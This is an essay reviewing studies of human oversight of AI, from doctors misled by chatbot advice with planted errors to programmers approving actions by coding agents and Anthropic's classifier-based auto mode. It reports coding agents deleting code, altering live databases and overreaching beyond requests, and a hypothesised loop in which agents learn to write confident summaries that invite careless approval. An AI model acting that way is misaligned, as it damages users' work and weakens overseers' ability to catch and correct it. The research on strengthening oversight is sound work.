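Doctors offered sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, while those offered recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores in the affected cases by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so many of them chose to look at advice that misled them.

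The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Doctors who never saw the recommendations might also have scored below 84.9 percent. The recommendations contained errors in half of the cases, which is a high rate. If real systems make fewer errors, doctors will do better on average but will have less reason to question the advice.

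*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) includes the missing comparison. Its 46 doctors answered 70.8 percent of questions correctly by themselves and 82.6 percent with an AI model, so the AI helped overall. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer about 65 percent of the time. Doctors who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77 percent of the time when the model cited a source, compared with 34 percent when it didn't. But doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice 35 percent of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92 percent when it didn't. The questions with citations may have differed in other ways, but citations seem to have made doctors more willing to agree without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

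Warnings about specific cases may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another randomised trial with planted errors, some of the 72 doctors saw a traffic-light rating beside each recommendation, based on three other AI models' assessments of its accuracy. These doctors, who also saw ChatGPT's benchmark scores, did 7.6 percentage points better than those who saw the recommendations alone. But a doctor who follows the rating is in effect leaving the checking to other AI models, and will be misled when they all make the same mistake.

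Overriding the AI can also be a mistake, because it may replace a good decision with a worse one. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, a 2026 experiment with 228 doctors, used difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the researchers' model did worse on complex cases than on the rest. Without advice, the doctors chose the best treatment only 47.1 percent of the time. On cases like these, both the AI and the person checking it are unreliable.

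### What Article 14 asks of people

European law nonetheless relies on that person. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. They are meant to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of this oversight as reducing the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove.

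The medical evidence suggests that the power to override is the easiest of these to provide, but is little evidence by itself that supervision works. Clinicians in New York could override drug alerts and did so more than 99 percent of the time. Doctors using a chatbot could override it too, but often accepted wrong answers. Being able to disagree with the machine didn't ensure that either group did so in the right cases. Awareness of automation bias doesn't seem to be enough either, since the doctors in Pakistan had just had 20 hours of training on the limits of AI. Without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell whether the training reduced the bias, but the bias that remained was large.

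Gaube and colleagues draw on critics who go further, including Ben Green, who has argued that people cannot do some of the oversight that laws demand. Sarah Sterz and her co-authors stress that an overseer needs real control over the outcome as well as an understanding of the system. Without that control, the arrangement makes a person responsible for harm they cannot prevent, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone, and leads everyone else to believe that someone is in charge.

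These are good reasons not to treat a human overseer as proof of safety, but weaker reasons to drop the requirement for one. A hospital that removed the doctor would also lose the doctor's judgment in cases where the doctor was right and the machine was wrong. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and spreading it over several layers. For example, a radiologist might correct one report while someone else reviews the system's errors over weeks for patterns that no individual reader could see.

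Companies were due to meet the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the law, in force since 27 July, postponed the deadline to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. A hospital could test its own oversight before then by planting known errors in practice cases, as the researchers in Pakistan did, and counting how many its doctors catch.

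## Developers supervising AI coding agents

A programmer who uses an AI coding agent hands over most of the work, whereas a doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the diagnosis. The agent is a language model with access to the programmer's files and command line. If asked for a billing page that can handle refunds, it reads the existing code, edits it, runs the tests and keeps revising until the tests pass or it needs the programmer's input. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

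*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the programmer has to check both the code and the agent's actions while writing it, because the effects of an action may never show in the code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions internal incidents in which the agent misread an instruction and deleted versions of the code from a shared server, or tried to change the structure of a live database.

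A programmer can approve each action before it runs, let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong, or review the finished work. Approving each action means making dozens of small judgements. A programmer who lets the agent run is monitoring passively, or not supervising if they don't watch. Reviewing the finished work leaves time to think but comes too late to stop the agent from deleting something.

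Most developers seem to combine several ways of supervising agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 69 percent said they interrupted or redirected the agent while it worked, 52 percent checked the result afterwards, and 31 percent reviewed changes step by step. Half said they set limits in advance, such as folders the agent may not touch, and 40 percent said they let it run with little active monitoring.

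### Approval fatigue

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. Neither figure by itself is evidence of carelessness, because if 98 percent of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 percent of all requests. The same reasoning applies to a high override rate for prescribing alerts.

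A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

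That drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the problem, since about five in six testers approved the command even when they had seen few requests. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than they would on their own projects. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing the requests, which may have biased it, but only a very large bias could turn good supervision into a rate of 13.6 percent.

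Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. This suggests that people read a proposal when they understand what it means for their project, although a rejection may only reflect a different preference. Requests to approve individual actions often don't make the consequences clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, a few of which also involved automatic approval, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

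Practitioners' own accounts are more favourable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. About three quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate. Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may come from tiredness or a deadline. Letting a tool learn from those approvals would be the same mistake as letting an alert filter learn from doctors' overrides.

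### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes as people gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt more. They do so in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds long.)

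Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve every step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it matters. If so, experienced users are focusing their supervision better. But the figures also fit growing complacency, if good results lead people to stop checking and most interruptions have little to do with safety. The reasons people interrupt don't show which explanation is right. About 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

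The rise in interruptions could also come entirely from experienced users letting the agent run freely more often. Suppose, hypothetically, that both new and experienced users interrupt 1 percent of turns when approving each action and 21 percent when the agent runs freely. If new users let it run freely in 20 percent of turns, they interrupt 5 percent of turns overall (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21). If experienced users do so in 40 percent, they interrupt 9 percent, though they are no more watchful than new users in either mode. Anthropic adds that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

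To tell whether experienced users' supervision is better targeted or just complacent, a researcher would need to know how many harmful actions the agent attempted on comparable tasks and how many the user stopped in time. If experienced users stopped a larger share than less experienced users did, their supervision would be better targeted. If they interrupted more often but stopped a smaller share, the extra interruptions would do little for safety.

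Code review records come closer to this but have the same gap. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pieces of agent-written work, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient about all code.

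Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely. But reviewers mostly comment to point out problems, so they would also comment less if the code improved. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they cannot rule out that the reviewers were right to approve more. Counting the defects found after approval would help show whether they were.

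### Programmers who were sure the code was right

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by deciding in advance which code would be wrong. Each of their 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, had an agent write six short functions in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one was wrong but passed the automatic checks, and one was wrong and failed them, with a comment explaining the problem.

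Participants had to get the code to pass the checks before handing it in. They could also read and edit it, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had actually performed.

The developers readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent), excluding one silent-defect task that produced no usable result. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 after a miss and 4.30 after a successful fix.

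Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect. Participants who missed a defect had usually done some checking. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

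| Participant's progress | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the required check | 33 | 32 |
| Tested something specific to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, including two cases outside this sequence | 10 | 18 |

Many participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent whether its code was right. In five cases, a participant produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant, rather like the drivers on Volvo's test track who looked straight at the obstacle and hit it. Participants checked about as often in the second round, but their checks led them to the defect more often. Seeing their earlier mistakes may have taught them to check more effectively, but it also made at least one participant suspect a trap, which a programmer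 at work would have less reason to do.

Eye-tracking data from smart glasses did not show who would catch a defect. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants' eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect (147) than when they missed it (167). But the pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, whose eyes settled on about seven more points per minute during the task they got right. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish the outcomes either. A camera like the ones that monitor Tesla drivers might detect that a programmer has left the desk, but this evidence suggests it could not detect whether a programmer at the desk was checking the right thing.

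Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether participants caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though the longer figure includes repair time. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught it (62 percent, compared with 43 percent), which is consistent with reading and thinking. An employer who judged supervision by keystrokes could therefore rate less effective supervision more highly.

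A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This could mean that complacency returns quickly, but the second group had only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before.

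The 39 percent figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. Real work could be harder or easier. The agent was wrong in four of the six tasks, so participants had more reason for suspicion than someone whose agent has been right all week. But nothing was at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more carefully if something had been.

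### Why asking more can catch less

If a reviewer's attention is limited, each harmless request uses up some of the attention needed to catch a harmful one. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day and four of them are harmful. A reviewer who has to approve all 200 gets tired and catches 30 percent of the harmful ones, or 1.2 on average. If a filter instead flags only 20 actions, including three of the four harmful ones, a fresh reviewer who catches 80 percent of those three stops 2.4 on average.

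The second reviewer sees a tenth of the actions and stops twice as many harmful ones, even though the filter misses one of the four harmful actions. But if the filter flagged only one of the four, the second reviewer would stop 0.8 on average, and it would be better to ask for approval of every action.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked through the same trade-off with a simulated reviewer and 125 actions, each scored for risk. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

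r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where n is the number of requests so far and C the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C at 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 requests and then gets steadily worse, until from the 65th onwards they catch only one dangerous action in five.

| Requests before tiring | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about all |
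|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking about roughly two thirds of the actions was safer than asking about all of them. That share is far higher than the tenth in the invented example, probably because Turan chose hard cases, in which a person ought to see 83 of the 125 actions. The safest share should be much lower in ordinary work, where most actions are harmless. Turan stresses that the result follows from assuming that the reviewer tires, and that nobody has yet fitted the curve to real people.

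Anthropic's testers also got worse as the requests piled up, but they caught 17 percent of harmful actions at the start, while Turan's reviewer starts at 100 percent. If a fresh reviewer catches 17 percent and a tired one catches 5 percent, the reviewer in the 200-action example stops 0.5 harmful actions with the filter and 0.2 without it. Asking the reviewer about fewer actions still works better, but most of the harmful actions get through either way.

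Protection can also be worse when an agent makes fewer approval requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve each action. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

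In Yan's experiment, the rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but among people who used them, the rate of blocking overreach was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about fatigue. It does show that reducing the number of requests doesn't help if people judge the remaining ones badly.

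### Replacing routine approvals with a classifier

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code takes most of these decisions away from the user. A classifier, itself an AI model, judges actions before they run. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, skip this check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. For the rest, a quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flags. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

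Anthropic reports that, in tests on real use inside the company, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions and missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which the agent had overreached. At these rates, it would on average stop 3.3 of the four harmful actions among the 200 in the example and needlessly block less than one, which is better than either of the invented reviewers.

The 17 percent miss rate represents only about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. All 52 were actions that an employee had refused or that had been flagged later, so the classifier's performance on overreach that nobody noticed is unknown. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it.

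The classifier caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did. It blocked 89 percent of them, including 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, which are easier to catch than those an agent issues when it oversteps in trying to help. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that automatic approval systems, including auto mode, missed much of the harm when it wasn't apparent from the text of the command.

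When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it described the feature as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, while still advising them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice works only if people can still review carefully on the rare occasions when it matters, after months of leaving everything else to the classifier.

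### Whether agents wear down the people who oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that people can supervise AI agents, because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and code faster than anyone can follow, so the user takes shortcuts, such as accepting code because it passes the tests. Like Bainbridge, they expect people to lose skill as they practice less.

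Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a possible feedback loop, which they have not measured. If a company trains or evaluates its agents on users' approvals, an approval from a tired user counts as a success. The agents may then start writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next careless approval more likely.

Their claim is best supported within a single session, where Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they received more requests. Code review records spanning months are ambiguous. The evidence that supervisors need programming skill is stronger than the evidence that agents erode it, which comes largely from other fields and from users' own reports. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often delegated work to agents were no better or worse at fixing silent defects than people who rarely did, though a study of 36 people could easily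 miss a moderate difference. Skill did matter, as the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17 percent.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers of agents to build in friction, for example by having users record their own view before they see the agent's, or state the assumption behind an approval. This fits the finding that programmers often checked the wrong thing, but *Looks Fine to Me* did not test such prompts. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike them. Another proposal is to let the agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review. The 39 percent rejection rate for plans gives this some indirect support.

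They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different work or more training. Participants improved from 28 to 51 percent after seeing their first-round results, which suggests that such feedback can help, although practice may account for some of the improvement. Measuring reviewers this way is also workplace surveillance, and managers could use the scores for other purposes. Mackworth's clock experiment supports giving people breaks, but watching a pointer is much simpler than reading code, so the right interval between breaks for programmers is unknown.

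Mitchell and colleagues argue that better displays help but do not solve the problem, and a study of a web-browsing agent supports this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study is too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence is still worrying because a supervisor who feels sure has less reason to check the work again.

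Another objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns something to read, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. Some of their remedies don't depend on anyone's attention in the moment. An employer can have someone who doesn't benefit from the work approve it, give programmers regular practice without AI, and stop rewarding people for volume. A better permission request would probably not have changed the behaviour of one practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues, who said that with three hours to deliver something, they read nothing, test whether it works, and ship it.
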